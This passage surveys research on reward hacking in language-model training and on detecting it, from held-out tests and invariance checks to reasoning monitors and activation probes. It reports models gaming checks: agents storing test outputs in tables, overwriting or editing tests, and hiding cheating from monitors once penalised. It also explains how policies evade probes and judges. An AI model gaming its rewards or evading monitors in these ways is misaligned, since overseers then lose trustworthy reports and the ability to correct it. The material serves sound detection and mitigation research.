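In one small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school maths problems. The researcher prompted the model to put its final answer between two tags and rewarded it only for using the tags, regardless of the answer. The share of responses with the right tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, which the researcher logged but did not reward, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

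After 20 steps, 97% of responses already had the tags, but only 6% had the right answer. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen an almost perfect run. The experiment used a single random seed, and the accuracy figure was approximate because the software took the last number in each response as the answer. In a test on 500 responses, 96% of those the rule marked correct were correct, and it recognised 91% of the correct ones. Errors that small can't explain a fall of almost 90%, unless the rule works much worse on the trained model's responses. In another run, the researcher rewarded both accuracy and tags, and both improved.

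Accuracy was easy to measure here because the problems came with an answer key, which could also have supplied the reward. Useful auxiliary metrics are usually harder to find.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test checks the same task as the reward, but on cases the model never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use such tests on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all of this in one query. The difference between the two scores is the hacking gap:

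hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a gap of zero with full marks is possible.

Most agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's size. Size predicts the gap in any single run poorly (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

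In these experiments, a search program ran the agent repeatedly without updating the models' parameters and, in some versions, built on whichever program had the best visible score. In one run on the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table-based program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it for its higher visible score.

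### Gaming and inability

Deliberate tricks like the stored table were rare, so most of the hacking gap must have other causes. An agent that can't make features work together will fail the hidden tests without exploiting anything. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we'd expect if much of the gap comes from lack of ability. In one typical failure on the database task, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and scored 100% on the visible tests but 35% on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate.

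They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents could combine features but had no incentive to, the extra tests should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Each explanation therefore seems right for some tasks.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Its developers worked with a different collection of test programs and never used *SpecBench*, so a gap of about 15 points on this task is not evidence that an agent exploited the visible tests. Almost all of the gap came from hidden tests that give the compiler invalid programs and expect an error, which the developers' own tests never did. Zhao and colleagues count the gap as reward hacking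 against the developers' tests, but it could equally be an ordinary oversight.

A program that doesn't run also has a gap of zero, because it fails both sets of tests, so developers should look at both scores and how they change. If the hidden score was always low, the policy may be unable to do the task. Inability is a much less likely explanation when the hidden score falls while the visible score rises, as happened when the search program replaced the real compiler with the table.

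Honest work also tends to score slightly lower on hidden data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably beat 50% accuracy, but an agent could raise its public score by fitting its predictions to the public labels. The median gap between public and hidden accuracy was 25 points in runs that language-model judges labelled as hacking and 0.5 points in runs labelled honest. But 69% of the honest runs scored worse on the hidden data, so if every run with a positive gap were flagged as hacking, about four in five flags on this task would be false. The size of the gap separates the two groups much better, though partly because the judges saw the hidden scores before labelling the runs.

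Even on short programs, hidden tests flag some honest attempts and miss some heuristics that work only on certain inputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held back up to ten tests for each of 154 hard programming problems. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, Anthropic's Claude Code agent submitted six programs that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers classed one as a reward hack, three as heuristics, and two as honest attempts. Three more heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones.

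Language models that read the submitted code did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and missed no known hack. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases, and people didn't review most of the programs that no detector had flagged. These programs are also short enough for a judge to read in full, unlike a 50,000-line compiler. A third detector flagged any change to the test files. It gave false alarms when Google's Gemini agent deleted a test file after finishing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up.

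### Invariance tests

Some changes to a task shouldn't affect whether an answer is right. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, use this to detect cheating on logic puzzles about trains. In their simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions. Compare two answers:

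- A train goes east if it has a red car.
- Train0 goes east, and train1 goes west.

A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of trains. Isomorphic perturbation testing renames the trains to t1 and t2, renames their cars as well, and changes nothing else. It then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule still works, but the list fails because it doesn't mention t1 or t2. Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

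Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 wrote an answer in the form of a general rule, but the rule only said that a train goes east if it has any of the particular cars on a list. Renaming the cars revealed that the rule depended on their original names.

Invariance tests can also be applied to code, as in the median task from earlier. Adding 10 to every number in a list should raise the median by 10. A program with stored answers for [3, 1, 2] fails on [13, 11, 12], and the tester doesn't need to know either median. But a program that always returns a single entry from the middle of the sorted list passes this test even on even-length lists, where it should average the two middle entries. If it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 13 for [11, 12, 13, 14]. Reversing the sign of every number exposes the error, because the program returns −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4] when the test requires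 −3, the negative of its earlier answer. An invariance test can work without an answer key, but someone has to think of a change that exposes the particular error.

The renaming test has a similar limitation. A model could pass it without finding a general rule by listing each train by its full description instead of its name. False alarms should be very rare, though, since a rule that never mentions names can't depend on them. The test relies on someone knowing that the names are irrelevant, which is the kind of outside knowledge that Moya and colleagues prove a monitor needs.

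### Shortcuts after reinforcement learning

On 1,000 of these puzzles, none of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, produced any shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced more shortcuts at higher reasoning-effort settings.

| GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule (%) |
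|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 32 | 23 |
| High | 84 | 44 |

With the extra effort, real solutions increased far more than shortcuts did. The smaller GPT-5-nano used shortcuts on 74% of the hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 used only four shortcuts across all 1,000 puzzles.

This comparison doesn't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones were trained with RLVR. Two open models from the Olmo 3 family, which are known to have been trained with RLVR, produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13 shortcuts.

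Helff and colleagues obtained much better evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One run rewarded answers that worked on the original puzzle, with the score on the renamed puzzle logged as an auxiliary metric. The two scores rose together until about step 250. The rewarded score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, which rewarded success on the renamed puzzle, the gap stayed near zero.

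A lack of ability can't easily explain this gap, because both copies started with the same ability and trained on the same puzzles. A weak verifier was enough to cause the shortcuts in this model. But the result comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, and the plain verifier accepted an especially easy trick.

### How early the policy can earn the reward

Cheating is often less work than doing the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) bases a metric on this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The test cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records how often the forced answers earn the reward. A model that solves the task usually needs most of its reasoning, but one that has found the answer hidden in the prompt can earn the reward almost at once, even if it goes on to write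 a long, plausible derivation.

Suppose the software tests the first quarter, the first half, the first three-quarters and all of the reasoning. If an honest model earns the reward 5%, 10%, 30% and 90% of the time at these points, its average is about 34%. A cheating model with rates of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% averages about 88%. The actual metric is similar to this average. It is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. The method flags any response that scores higher than the untrained policy's average.

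The researchers tested this by planting loopholes, including one in which the problem's identification number was also its answer. To label the responses, they replaced that number with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem. On maths with this loophole, the effort measure reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. On code, the effort measure reached about 0.6, while a smaller model that read the reasoning scored under 0.1.

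Another verifier accepted any negative number. The trained model reasoned normally and added a minus sign at the end, so its reasoning looked legitimate. When it was forced to answer early, its answers were also negative and earned the reward long before it had solved the problem.

The effort measure and the model that reads the reasoning fail in different cases. When using the hint required several steps of calculation, the model being tested had to write them down, which made its use of the hint easier for a large reader model to notice. The effort measure works best on tricks too simple to need any explanation. It fails completely if the model being tested stops writing its reasoning, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model did after learning that the word "else" was enough to get its code accepted.

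It can also raise false alarms. A model that already knows the answer to an easy problem may still reason at length, so its early answers will be right without any cheating. Multiple-choice questions are also a problem because a model can guess early. If the untrained policy already cheats on some problems, the threshold starts too high and the method misses more hacks later. The researchers suggest setting the threshold with a small set of problems known to have no loopholes.

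### Stress tests for judges

When a language model supplies the reward, a policy may learn to write in a way that the judge overrates. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, check for this by rewriting each response in two ways. One set of rewrites changes only the layout, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points. The other changes the content but keeps the layout. If the score depends mostly on layout, the method flags the response. The measure is

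layout share = drop from changing layout / (drop from changing layout + drop from changing content)

plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In one example, a repetitive answer full of headings got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Its score dropped by 0.31 when the layout changed and rose by 0.12 when the content did. The formula then gives about 1.6, although the paper says that the measure always lies between 0 and 1. It still points the right way here, but it could behave erratically when the two drops nearly cancel.

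Akter and colleagues tested their full detector on 1,200 human-labelled responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, the detector found 78.6% of the responses that gamed the judge, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. Its false-positive rate was 6.2%, but this rose to 18.3% when the layout rewrites failed an automatic check that they kept the original meaning.

About 17% of the labelled responses were gaming the judge. If the rate were only 2%, about four in five of the detector's warnings would be false.

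In runs with ten checkpoints, the detector gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Part of the detector tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human scores, so a developer who wanted the same early warning would probably have to keep paying for human ratings during training.

Rephrasing a trained model's responses can also show how much of its improvement is real. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with GRPO against a model that scores each reasoning step. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

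### Knowing when hacking began

Researchers can judge whether a metric warns in time only if they know when the hacking started. To make this known, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores the response normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as praising itself. Training uses the total, and the first judge's score serves as the auxiliary metric.

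In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, hacking began around step 116 when the bonus was for particular words, step 301 when it was for a layout, and step 478 when it was for self-praise. Checking only the first 200 steps would have missed two of these three hacks. In two of the eight settings tested, hacking never began. Hacking tended to begin sooner if good responses already contained the rewarded feature more often than bad ones did, because training on real quality then made the feature more common too.

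The same experiment shows how an auxiliary metric can share the reward's weakness. On a strict test of following instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to the same features as the reward did.

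### Comparing several rollouts

GRPO already produces a group of rollouts for every prompt, so a detector can compare them. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether comparison helps language models find hacks. They collected 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. GPT-5.2's F1 rose from 45% when it read one session at a time to 63% when it read several together. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single sessions but missed most of the hacks, and it improved by 34 points when it could compare ten sessions.

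The detectors caught mechanical tricks, such as edited tests, well but did badly on tricks that depend on what the user meant. They also too often treated the user's acceptance of the work as proof that nothing was wrong.

Comparing the sessions in a group worked best when most were honest, and it got steadily worse as hacks became more common. In training, the method could therefore fail when hacking is widespread, which is when it is most needed. If seven rollouts in eight edit the tests, for example, the honest one looks like the exception. Comparing new rollouts with some saved from early in training might help, provided the early ones were honest.

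False alarms could also be a problem. The detectors unanimously flagged 3.5% of the honest sessions. At that rate, if hacks made up 2% of all rollouts, false alarms would outnumber hacks. The sessions were also artificial. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them on request, and human reviewers kept the realistic ones, so hacks that emerge during training may look different.

### Statistical alarms

The easiest metrics to collect use only numbers that the training software already has. In the experiments with planted maths loopholes, two of these metrics, reasoning length and KL divergence, changed in much the same way whether or not the model was cheating.

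*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (August 2026) tests a more elaborate alarm of this kind. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The testbed has a flawed reward that favours yellow tiles and a true score that favours solving the puzzle quickly.

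The alarm uses 2,000 logged games by a trusted policy. For each game, it divides the probability that the new policy would make the same guesses by the probability that the logging policy made them. This ratio is the game's weight. If the two policies play alike, the weights are similar. If they don't, a few games carry nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, here as a share of all the games:

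effective share = (sum of the weights)² / (number of games × sum of the squared weights)

The value is 1 when all games have equal weight and 1/2,000 when a single game has all the weight. The author decided in advance to treat any value below 0.05 as an alarm.

| New policy | Effective share | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three policies that exploit the flawed reward | 0.00 each | Yes |
| Much better player | 0.03 | Yes |
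| Worse player that does not exploit the reward | 0.12 | No |
| Policy trained on the flawed reward that did not learn to exploit it | 0.48 | No |
| Honest policy trained with slightly different settings | 0.64 | No |

The alarm measured distance from the trusted policy. It flagged all three hacked policies, which happened to be far away, but it also flagged a player whose true score was about twice the trusted policy's, and it missed the policy that had simply got worse.

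To test this, the author compared a hacked policy with an honest one about equally far from the trusted policy. Several of six statistics still differed between the two. But the author had also required beforehand that a statistic track the gap between the flawed reward and the true score much more closely than it tracked distance, and none did.

Another statistic, the share of guesses that the trusted policy would almost never make, looked more promising. It was at most 5% for the honest policies, 12% for the worse player and 15–16% for the hacked policies. But nobody has tested it on a policy that cheats using ordinary guesses.

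The author created these hacked policies by training the model to imitate a scripted cheater, after seven attempts to produce one through reinforcement learning with GRPO failed. Policies that gradually learn to cheat might stay closer to the original model and be harder to detect.

The choice of auxiliary metric also matters. One of the hacked policies solved 64.5% of its puzzles, up from 53.0% for the model it started from, but it took more guesses, so its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A metric that counted only solved puzzles would have shown an improvement.

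### The metrics side by side

| Metric | What it measures | Hacking it can detect | Typical false alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Success on unseen cases of the same task | Stored answers and code that fits only the visible tests | Lack of ability, missed edge cases, slow but correct code | Wrong behaviour that the hidden tests don't cover |
| Invariance tests | Whether an answer survives a change that shouldn't matter | Answers tied to names or particular inputs | Very few, if the change really is irrelevant | Errors that survive the same change |
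| Reasoning effort | How early in its reasoning the policy can earn the reward | Simple shortcuts, including ones the model never mentions | Easy problems, multiple-choice questions | Hacks as laborious as the task, models that write no reasoning |
| Stress tests for judges | How much the score depends on layout rather than content | Layout and style that the judge overrates | Rewrites that change the meaning | False content that the judge believes in any layout |
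| Comparison of rollouts | Differences between several attempts | Mechanical tricks that only a few attempts use | Some honest attempts | Tricks that most attempts share, tricks that depend on what the user meant |
| Statistical alarms | Distance from an earlier policy | Hacks that change behaviour a lot | Large honest improvements | Hacks that need only a small change |

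## Training on an auxiliary metric

If developers penalise whatever an auxiliary metric flags, the metric becomes part of the proxy reward. The flag rate can then fall either because the policy hacks less or because it hacks in ways the metric misses. Training on the metric worked well for Helff and colleagues' renamed train puzzles. But on larger tasks, the metric usually depends on a language model's judgement or on readings of the policy's internal activity, and a policy has more ways to evade those.

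### Four uses of a metric

Developers can simply watch a metric, stop or reject a run when the metric looks bad, discard the rollouts it flags, or penalise those rollouts. The optimisation pressure on the metric increases roughly in that order.

Monitoring an auxiliary metric without training on it doesn't change the model's updates. Using the metric to reject a run selects among whole models, but this selection is weak because developers can do so few runs. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, compares validating with a metric and training on it to two ways of finding a French speaker. Validating is like asking strangers without warning to translate a phrase, which works well. Training is like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for saying the phrase in French, which doesn't work because people will look up the translation.

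In MacDermott's numerical example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one that shares its developers' aims. 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If developers discard every model that fails, half of the remaining models are aligned. If they instead penalise failure during training and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model passes, but still only about 10% are aligned.

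Rejecting models that fail is expensive because only 18% pass, so developers would need five or six full training runs on average to get one that does. Rejection also helps little when few models are aligned to begin with. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the passing models are aligned.

Discarding and penalising affect every update. Suppose a group of eight Fibonacci programs contains one correct program, two hacks and five failures. The monitor, meaning the program or model that looks for hacks, catches one hack and misses the other. GRPO then gives these advantages:

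| Use of the monitor | Correct program | Missed hack | Caught hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Discarding the caught hack | +1.58 | +1.58 | No update | −0.63 |
| Subtracting 1 from its reward | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Subtracting 2 from its reward | +1.46 | +1.46 | −1.88 | −0.21 |

The missed hack always scores as well as the correct program, and both interventions reinforce it more strongly than training without them would. The gap between the missed hack and the caught one measures how strongly training favours hacks that escape the monitor. It is zero when developers only monitor, 2.3 with the smaller penalty and 3.3 with the larger one. Discarding the caught hack also favours the missed one, but does not penalise the caught one.

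### Reading a model's reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) first showed how well such a monitor could work on a frontier reasoning model, then OpenAI's most advanced. During training, the model had found two ways to avoid running the tests, and both spread to nearly every coding environment. The monitor, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the agent's written reasoning. It flagged one of the two hacks before the researchers noticed it, and they then repaired the environments.

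The 95% figure covers only two hacks, both simple enough for a text search to find afterwards. The monitor also flagged subtler hacks, but nobody knows how many it missed.

The researchers then tested a penalty on a less advanced model. The model was able to edit the tests, although they told it not to in the prompt, and they rewarded it only if it passed the tests without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning. To find out whether it had really cheated, they restored the original tests and ran them again.

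Early in training, the penalised model wrote more genuine solutions than one trained without the penalty, and it cheated no more often. Later it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed this, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. It cheated less overall than the unpenalised model, but a developer relying only on the monitor would have thought it hardly cheated at all.

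Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to reject finished answers, allowing up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the penalised model did better under this test too. From about a quarter of the way through, a growing share of the penalised model's accepted answers were cheats, while the share stayed low for the unpenalised model. However, midway through training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce any acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

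The monitor in the penalty experiment couldn't see the model's actions, which made cheating much easier to hide. A monitor that saw the edited tests would probably have caught many of these cheats. Using a metric only for monitoring may still put slight pressure on it, because developers who fix only the flaws it reveals leave the others for training to reinforce. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility but found no evidence of it.

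### Monitoring what agents do

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team penalised agents for their actions and reported much better results. The team first reviewed its agents' attempts to repair software and sorted suspicious behaviour into seven categories. On average, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
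| Tampering with tests | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Writing the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |

The first five behaviours exploit something the environment leaves exposed. The team had already closed many of these openings, and attempts in which the agent tried them passed less often than average. In the last two behaviours, the agent searches for the answer, and those attempts passed more often. These figures don't show what caused the differences, since agents may be more likely to tamper with tests when they are already stuck.

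The monitor checks a log of each attempt against a list of patterns, such as opening the original programmers' fix. The log includes the attempt's commands, network access, opened and edited files, and final patch. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that could leak and how to respond. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the software penalises individual tokens instead of the whole attempt.

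The team updates the list of tricks as the policy changes. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new tricks that recur.

With monitoring, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three SWE-bench variants, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the monitored model would have ranked lower on a leaderboard.

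The same kind of monitor supplied the penalty during training and measured the results. The policy had trained to avoid triggering it, so some of the solutions counted as clean could be hacks that it misses. If the rise in clean solutions were entirely false, about a third of the solutions counted as clean would have to be undetected hacks. That would be a lot for the reviewing agent to overlook, so I expect much of the improvement is real, but independent audits would give a firmer answer.

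### Signals from inside the model

A monitor can also use a model's internal activity as it writes. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models on programming problems in an environment where the models could overwrite the test function. To detect shortcuts, they wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, with one speaker gaming a measure and the other doing the job properly. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence as a direction, and scored each rollout by how far its activity lay along that direction.

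Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's score exceeds its group's average. In the more successful version, the software multiplies the reward of every above-average rollout by

1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

with α set to 2. Wu and Tang describe this as a discount, but it is harsher than that. The fraction is at least α/2, so with α at 2 the multiplier is never above zero. At z = 1 it is −0.46, which turns a full reward of 3.5 into −1.6.

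The method cut the hack rate of Phi-4-mini from 99.9% to 24.9% and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.9% to 15.1%. Two Qwen3 models improved by similar amounts. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of new problems after training with the method, compared with 1.2% after training without the discount and 15.2% after training in an environment without the flaw. Wu and Tang counted hacks by checking what the models did, so a model couldn't improve these figures just by lowering its shortcut score. A penalty from an ordinary language-model judge did nearly as well, cutting Phi-4-mini's hack rate to 31.6%.

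Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used an easier task in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. A model had to combine numbers to reach a target that it could find by opening a forbidden file. After ten updates with ordinary GRPO, the model opened the file in every rollout. Penalising an internal score nearly eliminated this hacking, and the model solved 96–98% of the problems without opening the file. Discarding the rollouts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

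Models trained with the penalty also avoided a similar forbidden file in chess puzzles, opening it at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 99% after ordinary GRPO. But the number task was easy to solve without cheating, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. The penalty may be less effective when a task is hard to solve honestly.

Training can lower an internal score by making the model write different rollouts or by directly changing the activity that produces the score. When Fel and colleagues allowed direct changes, the accuracy of the original probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, fell from 98% to 57% (guessing would give 50%). When they did not allow them, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe fitted to the trained model was 97–98% accurate in every case, so the information was still present in the model's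 internal activity.

The best choice of metric can also depend on the size of the penalty. In one comparison, *hacktrace* (2026) tested a penalty based on its detector against one based on self-reports. At a penalty strength of 1, policies under the detector penalty stopped cheating late in training, while those under the self-report penalty cheated in about half of their passing solutions. At half that strength, over an earlier stretch of training, the cheating rates were 95% under the detector penalty and 41% under the self-report penalty.

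### Penalties and screening over ten seeds

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of these methods. Wong et al. trained Qwen3-4B in three environments and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The model wrote no reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers and internal activity.

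| Task | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the test function |
| Medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, or 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
| Short biographies | Points for detail, accuracy and quality | Adding invented facts |

On the programming task, penalties from a probe or a language-model judge failed to prevent hacking in most runs. Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors worked at least as well as real ones that had equal or higher accuracy before training. The real monitors' mistakes weren't random, so the policy could learn which hacks a judge tends to fail to flag. For example, 29% of hacks came with an explanation after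 the code under the judge's penalty, compared with 5% without a monitor.

The penalty also has to make honest work pay better than hacking. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 1.55 before false alarms and 1.25 after them. More generally, honest work pays better if

penalty × J > (1 − p) × reward for passing

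where p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and J is the share of hacks that the monitor flags minus the share of honest attempts that it flags. When the penalty equals the reward for passing, J must exceed 0.80 on problems that the policy solves 20% of the time, but only 0.51 on problems that it solves 49% of the time. Easier problems also helped without any monitor. Hacking took over in all ten unmonitored runs on the hard problems and in six of ten on the easy ones.

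Increasing the penalty helps only if J remains accurate, and a larger penalty also increases the reward for lowering J. Wong and colleagues found that weak penalties didn't stop the hacking, and that strong ones stopped more of it but led to more evasion of the probes. With the strongest penalty, which rose in proportion to the monitor's score, the model ended up writing only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

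Screening, which discards flagged rollouts, put less optimization pressure on the monitor than penalties did. It did not help when the monitor was a judge. When the monitor was a probe, screening prevented the internal shift that penalties caused, but policies still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

Results also depended on the seed, which mainly changes the order of the training data. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, hacking didn't take hold and the internal activity didn't shift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking well, but the activity shifted about as much as it did with the ordinary probes. A developer who had tested only the original seeds would have thought the probe was safe to train on.

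They then applied these lessons to the other two tasks, using easier problems, more sensitive monitors, stronger judges, and, for probes, screening instead of penalties. On the medical questions, both kinds of monitor reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw. On the biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The November version claims only that some interventions returned hacking to its levels before training.

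### Fooling the monitor or changing its meaning

Wong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the policy writes hacks that the probe would have missed in the original model. In representation evasion, the same text produces different internal activity in the trained model, which the probe scores lower. In their runs, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed once hacking was common. They conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to evade a probe, contrary to earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues.

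Other researchers argue that a model trained on thousands of its own hacks stops representing hacking as deceptive, so a deception probe has less to detect. On this view, the shift doesn't mean the model has learned to fool the probe. Internal activity also shifts, though less, in models that hack without a probe penalty.

A follow-up experiment in the same coding environment supports this view. A model trained without a monitor, only to imitate the hacks of probe-evading policies, shifted about as much as those policies had. It also became more willing to endorse overriding tests when asked. But the penalty had helped select those hacks. Imitating disguised hacks from a model that had never trained against a probe produced about half the shift, so the penalty may still explain part of the effect.

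Fel and colleagues avoid describing such changes as deliberate concealment, because training favors whatever lowers the loss. The right remedy still depends on the cause. If the policy exploits the probe's blind spots, a more robust probe should help. If the model now represents hacking as acceptable, even an excellent deception probe may not flag the hacks, and developers would need to change what the model learns from them. A newly fitted probe can show that hacks are still distinguishable from honest work, but not whether the model represents them as deceptive.

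Evasion isn't inevitable under either account. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) concludes that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector is very accurate and a strong penalty keeps the policy close to an honest starting model.

### Keeping a metric in reserve

Baker and colleagues could tell that their model was hiding its cheating only because they reran the original tests as a second check and kept the results out of the reward. Wu and Tang also counted hacks separately from the scores they penalised, as did Fel and colleagues. The Qwen Team's results are harder to interpret because they lack such a check.

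A metric held in reserve has to fail in different ways from the one used in training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a second language model in reserve as a judge would therefore have given little protection. Rerunning the original tests would have worked much better, because an explanation that persuades a judge doesn't affect test results. A new probe could also be fitted after training, but this requires examples correctly labelled as hacks or honest work.

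*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for good behaviour, and that some are more useful in training than held back. This second claim is clearly right for a metric that is almost impossible to game, such as the renaming test for train puzzles. Accurate audits are also valuable in training, as Moya and colleagues' corrections showed.

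Some researchers go further and suggest that developers could train on every detector they have, provided the detectors are varied enough. If each one misses different hacks, honest work may be easier to learn than a hack that gets past them all. Detectors that are all language models may not meet this condition, since Wong and colleagues' four judges failed in similar ways. Critics also object that developers couldn't tell whether the plan had worked if they kept no detector out of training. Random audits would be a fairly cheap way to check, if the auditors can recognise the hacks.

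## Other defences: better verifiers, safer environments, limits on optimisation

Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches leaves the flawed verifier in place. Developers can also improve the verifier, put it out of the policy's reach, correct the training update for the verifier's errors, or limit how far they optimise against it. Putting verifiers out of reach greatly reduces cheating in tests of finished models, but few studies have tried it during training. Correcting the update can help when developers know how often the verifier errs, but it fails when the verifier's errors match the model's own mistakes.

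### A second check on rejected answers

Rule-based answer checkers seldom accept a wrong maths answer but often reject a right one, so a second opinion is most useful on rejections. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of the answers they judged correct found only one mistake. Wrong rejections waste the most training early on, when the checker found no correct rollout for half of the prompts and GRPO therefore learned nothing from them. According to the language models, only 35% of prompts had no correct rollout at that stage.

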